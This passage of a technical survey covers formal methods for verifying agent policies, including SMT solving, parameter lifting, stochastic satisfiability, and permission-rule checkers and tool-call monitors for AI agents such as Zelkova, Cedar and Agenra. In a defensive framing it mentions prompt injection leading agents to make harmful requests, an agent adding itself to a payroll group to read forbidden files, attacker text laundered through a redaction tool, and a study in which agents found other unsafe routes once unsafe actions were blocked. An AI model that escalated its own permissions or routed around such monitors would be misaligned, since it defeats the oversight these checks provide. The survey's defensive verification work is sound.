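4. The theory solver now finds p = 0.5 and h = 0.0625, a violation in urgent mode.

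This method is called conflict-driven clause learning. In a larger problem, a clause learned from one calculation applies to every later combination of choices, so it can rule out many at once. If the learned clauses leave no combination to try, the formula is unsatisfiable.

### States that cannot reach harm

A model with many states needs one unknown value and one equation for each state. States that cannot reach harm need the value 0, because their equations alone may not determine it. Suppose the direct/review formula includes a success state that loops back to itself and has value s. Its equation is s = s, and the equation for the working state becomes

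h = 0.1p + (0.6 + 0.3p)s + 0.4(1 − p)h.

The solver can choose s = 1, which gives h = 1 for every p. It would then report that even an agent that always reviews is certain to cause harm. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, avoid this by using a graph search to find such states before writing the equations.

A search in advance is not enough if the policy can give transitions probability zero. Suppose a third action, "wait", leaves the state unchanged. If the agent always waits, the equation becomes h = h, which the solver can again satisfy with h = 1. One remedy is to require every action probability to be strictly between 0 and 1, but this excludes policies that never take one or more of the actions. The ranks that Junges and colleagues add to the formula cover those policies too.

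If the formula forbids negative values, false solutions can only overstate the probability of harm. They therefore cannot cause a wrong answer when the question is whether some policy keeps harm low. If the solver finds a solution with h ≤ 0.05, the policy in it meets the limit even if the solution is false.

### The cost of exact arithmetic

Multiplying p by h makes the equation nonlinear. SMT solvers handle linear conditions with fast methods from linear programming. For polynomial conditions, complete procedures typically divide the space of unknowns into regions where no polynomial changes sign, and the number of regions can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Since these threshold questions are ∃R-complete, no method is likely to be fast in every case.

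As in the hidden-risk example, solving for the state values in advance leaves only the policy's probabilities as unknowns, but the resulting expression can be huge. If a process must pass n stages and fails at stage i with probability xᵢ, it succeeds with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. Many real models produce smaller expressions. Jansen and colleagues report that a circuit model with about 300,000 states produced an expression with 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. They nevertheless conclude that the SMT approach does not scale beyond a few unknowns, which rules it out for the earlier controller with 1,400.

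Real arithmetic is still useful for requirements that standard model checkers cannot express. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) studies limits on how probability is spread over the states at each step, rather than on the chance of ever reaching a state. In one example, a process moves between states A, B and C, and the probability of being in B must be at least 0.249 infinitely often. If the process always moves to B when it is in A, this probability approaches 0.25, so the requirement holds.

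Even simple questions of this kind are as hard as problems about linear sequences that are not known to be decidable. Akshay and colleagues therefore search only for policies and proofs of a fixed form, built from linear expressions with unknown coefficients. Finding the coefficients is an ∃R problem, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. It finds a policy and proof of this form whenever they exist, but its failure does not show that the requirement cannot be met.

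### Parameter lifting

In the previous section, letting an informed driver choose a different probability at each exit gave an upper bound for the absent-minded driver. Parameter lifting automates this for parametric Markov chains. It gives each state its own copy of every unknown, then replaces each copy with a choice between the lowest and highest values in its range. This produces an ordinary MDP whose highest and lowest probabilities bound those of the original chain throughout the range. The method requires that each unknown has its own closed interval and that each transition probability only rises or only falls as an unknown increases.

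In an example by Jansen and colleagues, a process starts by moving to state A with probability x and to state B otherwise.

- From A, it reaches the target with probability 1 − y and moves to B with probability y.
- From B, it returns to A with probability y and otherwise reaches a dead end.

Suppose x is between 0.1 and 0.8, and y is between 0.4 and 0.7. The target is most likely to be reached when y is low in state A and high in state B. Parameter lifting lets y take a different value in each state, which gives an upper bound of 47/60 (about 0.783) and so proves that the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.8. The bound is fairly loose, since the true maximum with the same y in both states is 22/35 (about 0.629).

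A limit of 0.7 therefore also holds, but the first check cannot prove it. Splitting the range of y at 0.55 lowers the bounds to 0.7 for the lower half and about 0.688 for the upper half, which proves that the limit holds. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) addresses the looseness of the bounds with finer abstractions of the chain.

The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, so practical tools first test individual values to guess which parts will pass, then verify those parts. On three Bayesian networks with eight unknowns each, this determined whether the threshold was met for 80–90% of the possible values in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 unknowns, unless it makes little difference that states share unknowns.

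Neither parameter lifting nor SMT solving is always faster. One benchmark is a model of Herman's protocol, which lets a ring of processes recover from errors by tossing coins. On this model, which has 33 states and one unknown, SMT solving settled at least 99% of the unknown's range within 15 seconds. Parameter lifting settled 64% within milliseconds but only another 2% in the following hour. On a circuit model with 178 states and two unknowns, parameter lifting was faster.

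### Convex optimisation

Finding one good policy is often possible in much larger models. Sequential convex optimisation starts from a guess and replaces each product of unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate near the guess. For guesses p̂ and ĥ, the approximation is

p·h ≈ ĥp + p̂h − p̂ĥ.

In the direct/review example, the guess p̂ = 0.5 and ĥ = 0.0625 gives the approximation h ≈ (0.075p + 0.0125)/0.8. At p = 0.3, the approximation gives a harm probability of about 0.0438, compared with a true value of about 0.0417. Both are below the limit of 0.05, so the new policy meets it.

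In general, the algorithm uses a linear program to look for a better policy near its current guess, then computes that policy's true value with a model checker. If the value has improved, the policy becomes the next guess. Otherwise the algorithm searches a smaller area around the current guess. Jansen and colleagues report that this works for models with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of unknowns. Adding the model checker made the algorithm faster by several orders of magnitude.

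In one example of the method, a satellite can switch between 36 orbits and must avoid collisions with probability 0.995. Finding a memoryless policy took about 20 seconds in a model with 6,000 states. Finding a policy with more memory took about five minutes in a model with 288,000 states, but that policy roughly halved the average length of the satellite's path.

Like the gradient methods described earlier, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, so it can find a violation of a permission but can't prove a guarantee. Particle swarm optimisation, which tests many candidate values and moves them towards the most successful ones, has the same limitation.

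| Method | Can it prove that no policy meets the threshold? | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|
| SMT with real arithmetic | Yes | A few unknowns |
| Parameter lifting | Yes, if the bounds are tight enough | 15 unknowns |
| Particle swarm optimisation | No | Millions of states, 10 unknowns |
| Sequential convex optimisation | No | Hundreds of thousands of states, tens of thousands of unknowns |

### Combining SMT with a model checker

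A deterministic policy with limited memory involves only finitely many choices, so an SMT solver can search through them while a model checker does the arithmetic. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version in which the solver proposes a complete policy and the model checker evaluates it. If the policy fails, the model checker looks for a part of the Markov chain that is enough to cause the failure, and the solver rules out every policy that shares this part. The paper also describes an alternative that starts with all policies in one MDP and splits them into smaller groups until the bounds show that the policies in each group all pass or all fail.

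Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) present the tool SMPMC in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*. It uses the model checker Storm as a theory solver inside the SMT solver Z3, so it can reject a policy before Z3 has fixed all of the policy's choices.

The running example is a beetle on a 3 × 3 grid that must reach the north-east corner. The floor has four colours, and the beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Its direction on blue tiles must differ from its direction on yellow tiles.

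1. Z3 proposes a partial policy: north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. It has not yet chosen a direction for green.
2. Storm builds an MDP in which the beetle follows these choices but may move in any direction on green tiles, even a different one on each. It then computes the best achievable value.
3. The beetle never gets beyond its first two tiles, so the value is 0. Since the MDP includes every way of completing the partial policy, none can succeed.
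4. Neither of the two tiles is red, so the choice for red does not matter. Z3 learns that "north on yellow" and "west on blue" cannot both be part of a solution.

The learned clause rules out 16 of the 256 possible combinations of directions. A clause that also included the choice for red would have ruled out only four. SMPMC only has to check which choices affect the states that the process can reach to shorten the conflict. In the older method, generalising from a complete policy is NP-hard.

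If the best value in step 2 meets the threshold, the result is inconclusive, because the best policy may treat tiles of the same colour differently. Z3 then makes another choice. Once every choice is made, the MDP is a Markov chain and Storm can evaluate the policy directly. The search always ends, but it may have to examine every policy.

#### Several environments and extra constraints

SMPMC can also look for one policy that works in several environments. Z3 finds a candidate policy, then searches for an environment in which it fails. If it finds one, it adds this failure to its constraints and finds a new candidate. In the beetle example, the environment determines which of three corners the beetle starts from. The first candidate fails from the south-east corner, and the next one succeeds from all three.

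Users can add any logical constraint on a finite set of choices, such as a limit on the total cost of a design. They can also require the policy to be a small decision tree, which is easier for people to read. For each node of the tree, the formula includes variables for the feature the node tests, the threshold the feature is compared with, and the node's two branches. To give the policy a fixed amount of memory, SMPMC makes a copy of the model for each memory state.

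These choices cannot include arbitrary probabilities. In the absent-minded driver example, no deterministic policy causes damage of more than 1, but a randomised one can cause 4/3. A search over deterministic policies would therefore appear to prove that damage never exceeds 1.2, even though a randomising driver can exceed it. One could add a finite list of probabilities, such as multiples of 0.1, but the result would cover only policies that use those probabilities.

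#### Benchmarks

Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 problems, allowing 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. They compared it with PAYNT, a specialised tool for the same kind of search, and with Z3 alone on a single large formula. The single formula needs only linear arithmetic because each choice fixes the transition probabilities. For example, choosing "direct" gives h = 0.1, and "review" gives h = 0.4h. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

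| Type of problem | Problems | SMPMC | PAYNT (best version) | Z3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that works in all environments | 112 | 77 | not supported | 24 |
| Decision tree or cost limit, one environment | 72 | 54 | 54 | 31 |
| No extra constraint, all environments | 82 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| No extra constraint, one environment | 106 | 88 | 86 | 30 |

SMPMC's clearest advantage was on problems that combined decision trees with several environments. It solved all 24 problems that Z3 solved on its own, about 20 times faster on average, and another 53 that Z3 did not solve. On problems with several environments and no extra constraint, SMPMC and PAYNT each solved 16 that the other could not, so it may be worth running both.

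In one problem, an agent must collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. SMPMC took 16 seconds to show that no three-node decision tree works and about four minutes to find a five-node tree that does. The agent slips to the left 10% of the time, and under this tree the slips turn its path into a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid. No tool solved the problem within 30 minutes when the policy's form was unrestricted. A restriction can therefore speed up the search by leaving fewer policies to consider, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

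The number of states was a poor guide to difficulty. SMPMC solved a power-management problem with 1.65 million states in 46 seconds, after checking only two partial or complete policies. Another problem had 230 states but required more than 365,000 checks and took 406 seconds, whereas Z3 alone took 108 seconds. The search takes longer when more choices must be fixed before a check can show that a partial policy will fail.

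All the tools that used model checking computed values to a precision of 10⁻⁴, so a claim that no policy meets a threshold is less certain if the best value is very close to that threshold.

### Stochastic satisfiability

Storm still has to build the model's states, which may be impossible for a compact model. Stochastic satisfiability (SSAT) instead represents both the agent's choices and chance events as true/false variables in one formula. The variables have a fixed order. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) gives the standard rules for computing the formula's value:

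- for a choice variable, take the larger of the values obtained by setting it to true and to false;
- for a random variable that is true with probability p, take p times the value for true plus 1 − p times the value for false;
- when no variables remain, the value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise.

The threshold question is whether this value is at least θ.

The order of the variables determines what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose 20% of tasks are risky, and the agent succeeds if it reviews risky tasks and acts directly on the others. If the choice comes before the random variable, the agent does not know whether the task is risky, so its best option is to act directly every time, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If the random variable comes first, the agent can match its choice to the task and always succeed. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore achievable only when the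 random variable comes first.

If choices and chance can alternate freely, the threshold question is PSPACE-complete. If all the choices come first, it becomes the NP^PP-complete problem E-MAJSAT from the section on Bayesian networks. If there are no choices, it is PP-complete. *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) draws the same distinctions for a related formalism.

Putting all the choice variables first in the formula suits deterministic memoryless policies over a fixed number of steps. For example, with 20 observations and two actions, the formula begins with 20 choice variables, one for each observation, followed by random variables for every step and then a description of which runs cause harm. The policy is memoryless because the same choice variable applies whenever its observation appears. If the highest probability of harm is at most θ, no such policy causes harm with probability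 above θ over that number of steps.

Agents that remember some events but not others do not fit a single order of variables. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* extends SSAT by specifying, for each choice, which random variables it may depend on. It can describe NEXP problems, such as those in earlier sections with agents that forget or that observe separately.

#### Current solvers

Some solvers specialise in formulas where all the choices come before any chance events. *DPER* (2022) solves these with dynamic programming. Among the earlier tools it discusses, erSSAT uses failed choices to learn which others to avoid. DC-SSAT divides a formula into smaller parts and combines their solutions, and it can also handle formulas that alternate between choice and chance. MaxCount gives approximate answers to a related problem, with an error and confidence level that the user sets.

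General solvers, which don't restrict the order of quantifiers, have developed more slowly. *A Sharp Leap from Quantified Boolean Formula to Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Solving* (Chen, Huang and Jiang, 2021) described them as still "much lacking". The paper's solver combines methods for logical formulas with model counting, which counts satisfying assignments, and it outperformed earlier solvers on several benchmarks. Fan and Jiang's solver, presented in *SharpSSAT*, also returns functions that show how each choice depends on earlier random events. These functions are the policy, so a user checking an agent can inspect a violation as well as learn that one exists.

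*Generalized Craig Interpolation for Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Problems* (2012) applied SSAT to model checking, specifically to the probability of reaching given states. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) points out that standard SSAT allows only one probability threshold. Standard SSAT therefore cannot directly express a requirement that the same policy cause harm with probability at most 0.05 and finish the task with probability at least 0.9. Satisfiability modulo counting, the more general problem that the 2025 paper studies, allows several such thresholds in one formula.

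Randomised policies need choice variables that can take any value between 0 and 1. Stochastic SMT allows such variables, but few tools support it. *Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic* (2026) presents a tool for formulas in which all the choices come before the random variables. The only earlier tool its developers knew of was no longer available, so they had nothing to compare it with.

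## Checking permission rules with logic solvers

Permission rules for software specify which requests a system allows or refuses. They usually contain no probabilities, so an ordinary SMT solver can check them, often in a fraction of a second. Amazon was running such checks on its cloud services by 2018 and now offers them for AI agents. Agents need these checks because instructions hidden in a document or message can trick an agent into making harmful requests.

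### From rules to a formula

A request names a principal (the user or program that is asking), an action and a resource, such as a file. It may also carry details such as an amount or an internet address. Many rule languages combine permit rules with forbid rules, and allow a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does:

allowed = (permit₁ or permit₂ or …) and not (forbid₁ or forbid₂ or …).

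Suppose an agent handles refunds and can either pay one directly or send it for review. It has two rules.

1. Permit both actions.
2. Forbid "direct" when the amount m is above 100.

For an action a and an amount m, the formula is "not (a = direct and m > 100)". To compare new rules with the old ones, the solver searches for a request that the new rules allow and the old ones forbid. To check that the rules never allow a certain kind of request, it searches for an allowed request of that kind.

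| Question | Formula given to the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would lowering the limit to 50 allow anything new? | not (a = direct and m > 50), and a = direct, and m > 100 | No solution, so it would not |
| Would applying rule 2 only to new customers allow anything new? | not (a = direct and m > 100 and the customer is new), and a = direct, and m > 100 | A direct payment of 101 to an existing customer |
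| Do the original rules ever allow a direct payment above 500? | not (a = direct and m > 100), and a = direct, and m > 500 | No solution, so they never do |

When the solver finds no solution, the result covers every possible amount, which no finite list of test requests could do.

### Zelkova

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that checks the access rules of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its basic check is whether one rule set allows everything that another does, so users can write a requirement as a second rule set that serves as an upper or lower bound.

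For example, a university may want people to read its files only from its own network. The upper bound permits reads from that network and every other kind of action from anywhere. Anything the actual rules allow outside this bound must be a read from another network. A lower bound sets the minimum the rules must allow, such as the access a monitoring service needs.

Such checks can reveal gaps that are easy to overlook. One of their examples permits everyone to read a course's files but forbids students to read the exam answers. The forbid rule covers only students, so anyone outside the university can read the answers. Another example restricts who may send messages to a queue. One version of the condition requires a message to come from a given source. A slightly different version checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send messages by leaving it out. Zelkova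 correctly classifies the second version as open to the world and the first as not.

The formulas use integers, text and bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of zeros and ones. Bit vectors represent internet addresses, so the solver can prove that every address starting with 11.22.33 also starts with 11.22. Text is harder because rules may contain wildcards. To match the pattern ab\*bc, where \* stands for any characters, text must start with "ab" and end with "bc" without the two parts overlapping, so the formula must exclude "abc".

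Comparing rule sets that contain wildcards is PSPACE-complete. The solvers Z3 and CVC4 both failed to determine that no text matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, even though the first pattern is a special case of the second. Amazon therefore extended Z3 to convert patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read text one character at a time. Zelkova runs Z3, CVC4 and the extended version of Z3 in parallel and uses the first answer. In a sample of a million checks that had a solution, the extended version was fastest in only 525, but in many of those the other solvers never finished.

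Most real rules are much easier to check than the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returned "unknown" if the solvers ran out of time or the rules contained something it could not handle. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, for example to label storage folders as public or private.

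According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS expects a rule set to name a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and treats any other access as public. Another AWS tool, described in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, uses SMT to summarise a complicated rule set as a short list of statements about who has access.

### Cedar

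Zelkova had to handle an existing rule language, whereas *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a new one, designed partly so that a solver can always decide questions about its rules. Cedar has no general loops, and its whole numbers have 64 bits and can be multiplied only by constants. The competing language Rego can express more, but it is based on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

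Cutler and colleagues prove that their translation into SMT is sound and complete. If the solver finds no difference between two rule sets, there is none (soundness), and if it reports a difference, some possible request gets different answers from the two sets (completeness).

Groups make completeness difficult. A rule might apply if team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Cedar does not allow circular membership, so this can never happen, but a solver without that information would report a false counterexample. Adding the general condition "for all teams, no team belongs to itself" would make the problem undecidable. Cedar's translation instead adds the condition only for the finitely many teams that the rules refer to, and the proof shows that this is enough.

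In 2024 the soundness and completeness proof was on paper, and a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, was under way. Lean had already checked simpler properties, including the rule that forbid rules always override permit rules. The software that makes the decisions is a separate program written in Rust, so the developers compare it with the Lean model on random inputs. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

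One of their examples is a to-do list application that forbids interns from creating lists. A developer deletes the forbid rule and adds an exception for interns to the rule that permits everyone to create lists. But that permit rule also lets people see which lists they own. The solver finds an intern who could see their own lists before the change and can't afterwards. Across three applications, the median time to translate and solve such comparisons ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds.

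Missing information can also stop a rule from working. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. In the refund example, rule 2 produces an error if the request has no amount, so rule 1 permits the direct payment. Cedar's optional validator rejects rules that read an optional detail without first checking that it is present. But adding this check to rule 2 doesn't fix the problem, because rule 2 then doesn't apply to requests without an amount, so rule 1 still permits the direct payment. A safer version permits "direct" only when the amount is present and at most 100. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so it would refuse a direct payment with no amount.

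### Cedar rules for AI agents

Amazon now applies Cedar rules to AI agents through its Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore service. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a company post that promotes the service, explains that a gateway checks each tool call before the tool runs. Since the gateway is outside the agent, a manipulated agent can't bypass the rules by changing its own reasoning. The post suggests rules that let patients see only their own records, restrict appointment bookings to business hours and cap refunds.

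Before the rules take effect, an automated check looks for three kinds of mistake:

- rules that allow every request for some combination of principal, action and resource
- rules that refuse everything
- individual rules that have no effect.

Customers can also describe their rules in ordinary language and have the service write the Cedar code. A solver can't check whether the code matches what the customer meant. Buliani and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this translation, and their 99% figure is for a separate feature that checks the text a language model writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Cedar may be easier to write than that language, but people would still need to review the rules.

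### When permissions can be granted

All these checks assume that the rules and group memberships stay fixed. Suppose an agent isn't allowed to read payroll files but is allowed to add members to groups. A check of the current permissions would correctly find that the agent can't read the files, but the agent could add itself to the payroll group and then read them.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in 1976. Their model is a table with a row for each user, a column for each user or object, and a set of rights in each cell. If certain rights are present, commands can add or remove rights, or create users and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give someone a right they should not have.

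They proved that no algorithm can answer this question in every case. The table can serve as a computer's memory, with one user for each memory cell and rights that represent the cell's contents. Commands simulate the steps of a program, and creating a user adds a memory cell. If the last step of the program grants the forbidden right, deciding whether anyone can obtain that right requires solving the halting problem.

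Without new users or objects, there are only finitely many possible tables, so an algorithm could search them all. Many organisations use a more limited system in which administrators assign roles to people according to fixed rules. For example, a manager might be able to make someone an auditor only if that person is a clerk and not a cashier. With 30 roles, one person can have more than a billion combinations, and reaching a particular role may require a long sequence of assignments and removals. Deciding whether someone can obtain it is PSPACE-complete in standard versions of the problem. The problem becomes easy if no rule requires a person to lack a role. Extra roles then never prevent an assignment, so an algorithm can keep assigning every role the rules allow until it can add no more.

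One way to avoid the problem is to forbid the agent from taking any action that changes permissions. A solver can prove that the rules forbid all such actions, in which case the agent can't extend its own rights. But it may still gain rights if other users can grant them.

### When users are absent

Permissions can also be too narrow. In *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009) ask whether an organisation could still carry out a task if some of its staff were absent. They require that after any s users are removed, there are still d separate teams of at most t users each, and that each team has all the permissions the task needs.

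In their example, releasing funds requires permissions to endorse a request, issue a cheque and log the transaction. Five people work in the office, and only Alice, Bob and Carl can endorse. If any one person is absent, the others can still form two teams. If Alice and Bob are both absent, only one team is possible, because Carl is the only endorser left and can't be in two teams. If Carl is absent too, nobody can endorse a request.

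The general problem is NP-hard and belongs to coNP^NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that can be checked with an NP oracle. Here the certificate is a set of s absent users, and the oracle determines whether the remaining users can form the required teams. Li and colleagues left open whether the problem is complete for this class. If no users are absent, the problem is NP-complete. If one team of any size is enough, it takes linear time, because it is enough to check that at least s + 1 users hold each permission.

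The algorithm goes through possible sets of absent users and gives each case to a SAT solver. Skipping unnecessary cases reduced the search by several orders of magnitude in the reported tests.

### Permissions that run out

An agent may need a permission that it can use only a limited number of times, such as permission to send one message. The system's decision to allow a call then depends on earlier calls. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such permissions and a monitor that checks each tool call.

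In the opening example, an agent may delete A once and B once. The first permission in its list allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses up the first matching permission still available. Now suppose someone widens the first permission to allow one deletion of either A or B. The new list still allows either deletion on its own. But if the agent deletes A first, this uses up the first permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. The new list also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old one did not.

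Choosing more carefully which permission to use up would not always help. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a request for A must use up one of them, and it may not yet be clear whether the agent will need B or C next.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether a change keeps every sequence of calls that used to work and whether it allows any forbidden sequence. The table shows some of their results for the deletion example, with six sequences that should keep working.

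| Change to the permissions | Sequences that still work | Agenra proves that all old sequences still work | Allows a forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission to cover A or B | 4 of 6 | no | yes |
| Add another permission for A at the end | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Allow more deletions of B | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Reverse the order of the two permissions | 6 of 6 | yes | no |
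| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | no | no |

To prove that old sequences still work, Agenra compares how many uses of each permission remain under the old and new lists. A Python program proposes a set of matching pairs of counts. Lean code then checks that the new list allows every call that the old list allows, and that the counts after the call are again a matching pair. By induction, old sequences of any length still work. Some changes need no such search, because general proofs already cover them. These include raising a usage limit, adding a permission at the end and swapping two permissions that never apply to the same call.

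Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 changes that they wrote themselves, which they caution are not a representative sample. Agenra certified all 21 changes that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that did not. It certified 16 of the 21 with general proofs and the other five by comparing counts. Checking a change took about a tenth of a second.

They also certified a real change that raised an agent's limit from five free messages to ten in Dyad, an open-source AI app builder. The proof does not cover all of Dyad's behaviour, because Agenra's model leaves out that Dyad gives back a message if sending fails and resets the limit after a certain time.

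#### What remains trusted

In a larger example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The rules require that her address come from a particular directory, that the text come from a tool that removes private information, and that a reviewer approve the exact message. Lean checks several claims about the monitor, but each holds only under certain assumptions.

| Claim | Assumptions |
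|---|---|
| A change keeps every old sequence of calls | Calls run one at a time, and services return the same results under both sets of permissions |
| The text of the message came from the required tool | The tool removes all private information, and the system records every input |
| A search up to a fixed number of steps finds every forbidden sequence in the model | The model includes every result the tools can return and everything a reviewer might do |

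All the claims also assume that the Python code translates the rules correctly and passes on exactly the calls that the monitor has checked, and that tools do only what their descriptions declare. If an attacker controls the directory, for example, the agent could send the report to the wrong address even though the monitor enforces every rule.

The rules can also be incomplete. In the report example, they required the text to come from the privacy tool but did not restrict what went into that tool. An agent could therefore run an attacker's text through it and send the result to Alice. Adding a rule about the tool's input blocked this and kept all six legitimate ways of completing the task. Similarly, raising the limit on messages still allowed every old sequence but also let the agent send the report twice if the reviewer approved both messages.

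When Agenra can't certify a change, it can search all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, though the computation required grows quickly with the length. It looks for forbidden sequences and for at least one sequence that achieves something useful. If it finds neither, it labels the result "vacuous", since permissions that block every call would also prevent all forbidden sequences.

### Rules as a filter on actions

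A proof about permission rules does not establish the probability of harm or the expected payoff. Calculating either requires a probabilistic model, in which the rules remove the forbidden actions from each state. Suppose the refunds above 100 in the two-rule example are the risky 20% of tasks. Rule 2 then forbids "direct" on exactly those tasks, and the worst allowed policy causes harm with probability 0.04, as calculated earlier for the same ban. If direct payments of small refunds caused harm half the time instead of 5% of the time, the solver's proofs would be the same, but the worst case would rise to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both figures assume that the amount in each request is correct.

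Comparing two rule sets can be useful even when the probabilities are unknown. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, every policy that follows the new rules also follows the old ones. The highest possible probability of harm therefore can't increase, provided that refusing a request causes no harm. For example, lowering the limit on direct refunds from 100 to 50 preserves any existing upper bound on the probability of harm, but it may reduce the best achievable payoff because more refunds need a review.

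When permissions can run out, we have to compare sequences of requests rather than single requests, as the deletion example shows. We must check that the old permissions allow every sequence that the new ones do, which is Agenra's check with the old and new permissions swapped. The probabilistic model must also track how many uses remain, just as it must track what is left of a hard cost budget. Ten actions with a limit of five uses each can multiply the number of states by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

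Agents may also complete little useful work when a system blocks their harmful actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that used tools to carry out transactions. Even when the system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This finding comes from a single study and needs replication, according to the survey.

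## Bounding the risk of an agent's tool calls

The rule checks in the previous section treat every fact about a request as certain. But some permissions depend on facts that a system can only estimate, such as whether a file contains personal data. If a detector estimates that probability at 0.2, a rule against sending personal data doesn't settle whether the file can be sent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates an upper bound on the probability that a tool call breaks such a rule, and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

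A simpler approach is to round each estimate to yes or no, but this can hide a large combined risk. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service a prompt based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 that the messages are confidential. With a cutoff of 0.5, both count as non-confidential and the call goes through. Yet the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.7.

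### From a trace to a formula

The monitor intercepts each tool call before it runs, works out the state that would result, and checks that state. If the monitor blocks the call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

In the main example, an employee asks an agent to remove the sensitive parts of a.txt, combine the result with b.txt and send it to an outside supplier. The agent's trace (its sequence of tool calls) has four steps.

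1. Redact a.txt and save the result as i1.txt.
2. Join b.txt and i1.txt, and save the result as i2.txt.
3. Copy i2.txt to res.txt.
4. Send res.txt to the supplier.

A security engineer has already described in Datalog how each kind of tool passes on sensitive data. A Datalog rule derives a new fact from existing ones. For this trace, the rules are:

- i1 is sensitive if a is sensitive and the redaction fails
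- i2 is sensitive if i1 is sensitive
- i2 is sensitive if b is sensitive
- res is sensitive if i2 is sensitive.

The query is whether res is sensitive. The monitor links each fact to the facts that imply it, which gives a derivation graph. Tracing the graph back from the query leads to three base facts, which no rule derives, and to the formula

leak = (a is sensitive and the redaction fails) or b is sensitive.

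Among the base facts, a detector gives probabilities of 0.9 for file a and 0.2 for file b, and past failures give a probability of 0.1 for a failed redaction. To allow for limited test data, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using the upper end of a confidence interval. A tool that never failed in 100 trials would then be assigned a failure probability of about 0.03, at 95% confidence. If a trace relies on several such estimates, the chance that at least one is too low can exceed 5%.

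### Independence and the worst case

If the three base facts are independent, i1 is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the leak probability is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the facts may depend on each other. The redaction tool might fail only when a.txt is sensitive, so i1 would be sensitive with probability 0.1. In the worst case, i1 and b are also never sensitive together, so their probabilities add and the leak probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In the best case, the redaction tool fails only when a.txt is not sensitive, and the leak probability is 0.2.

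A monitor that blocks leak probabilities of 30% or more would allow the call under independence and block it under the worst case. The worst-case probability is exactly 30%, so a rule that permits "at most 30%" would allow the call in both cases. With a limit of 29%, either rule would allow the call under independence and block it under the worst case.

The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure may be close to 0.1. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example with illustrative numbers. For a patient with chest pain, two test results are abnormal with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, so the probability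 that both are abnormal would be 0.0006 under independence. If the first is abnormal 90% of the time when the second is, the correct figure is 0.018, thirty times as high.

### Three computations

Exact inference under independence is a form of weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all combinations of base facts that make the formula true. This is #P-hard. #P is the counting counterpart of PP, the class that describes Bayesian-network inference. Sampling gives a fast approximation but still assumes independence.

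A linear program gives the exact worst case by maximising the total probability of the combinations of truth values in which res is sensitive. It has one variable for each combination, which is that combination's probability. The constraints give probability zero to combinations that break a rule, match the known probabilities of the base facts and make all the probabilities add up to 1. The example has six facts and so 64 combinations, of which eight obey the rules. With 40 base facts, more than a trillion combinations would obey them.

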